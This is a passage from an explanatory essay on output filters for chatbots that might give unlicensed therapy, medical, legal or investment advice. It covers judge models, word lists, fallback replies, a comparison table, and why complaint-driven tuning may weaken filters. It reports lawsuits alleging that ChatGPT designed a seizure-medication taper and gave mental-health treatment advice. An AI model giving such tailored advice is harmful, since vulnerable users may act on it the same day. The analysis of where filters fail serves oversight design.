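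A conversation log would often contain useful evidence of therapy. If a chatbot names a disorder, sets treatment goals and checks the user's progress every week, a judge model could recognize something very like therapy. But a single reply suggesting a walk and an early night would look like ordinary wellness advice, even if it were part of that treatment, so the filter needs to see weeks of messages. The law also covers advertising and offering therapy. A word list is more useful there, because an advertisement for an "AI therapist" more or less states its purpose.

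An operator also has to decide what the system does after the filter blocks an output. A newsletter can leave out an article without harm, but someone who has just told a chatbot about thoughts of suicide shouldn't get an error message. The chatbot needs a safe reply ready, such as how to reach a crisis line.

Lawsuits have raised similar questions about medicine. The parents of a woman with epilepsy allege that ChatGPT effectively practiced medicine without a license when it designed a schedule for reducing her seizure medication, according to Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT*. The plaintiff in another suit alleges that ChatGPT broke California law by advising a man on mental health treatment, according to CBS News' *ChatGPT gave a man unlicensed medical advice, leading to mental health crisis*.

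The same schedule for reducing a drug can appear in a medical textbook and in a chatbot's reply to a patient who has asked how to stop taking it, but the patient may follow it that evening. A filter that sees the patient's question can catch the reply, so detecting it is easier than detecting advice based on a client file the filter can't see. It is still harder than recognizing a copied song, because a list of forbidden schedules would not distinguish the reply from the textbook.

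### Reference items and complaints

Filters work best when they have a reference item to match or a court has already ruled on the content, and worst when the category depends on a purpose or relationship that they can't detect.

| Material | What the filter can compare it with | What decides the hard cases |
|---|---|---|
| Repeat of a defamatory post | The statement a court ruled on | Whether the new wording or context changes the message |
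| New accusation | Nothing that a court has ruled on | Whether it is true |
| Complete copy of a recording | The rights holder's file | Who owns the rights, and whether the uploader has permission |
| Clip in a review or parody | The rights holder's file | The clip's purpose and its effect on the market |
| Legal, medical or therapeutic reply | A written policy | Whether it applies expert judgment to this person's situation, and in what role |
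| Short investment tip | A written policy | Whether the reader's circumstances determined it |

Operators can sometimes create reference items for advice, as British firms do for targeted support. A company could have lawyers approve a few hundred answers to common legal questions and let its chatbot choose among them. But a filter that sees only the text still couldn't tell whether the chatbot had chosen an answer to suit the user's own case.

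These fields also differ in who notices the mistakes. Record labels and politicians have reason to search for copies or repeated lies that a filter missed. Someone who gets tailored advice from a chatbot usually asked for it, and nobody else sees the reply. Nippon learned what ChatGPT had allegedly written for Dela Torre only because she filed it in court. But users notice when a filter blocks a reply they wanted. An operator that relies on complaints will therefore hear mostly about false alarms, and may loosen a filter that already misses too much.
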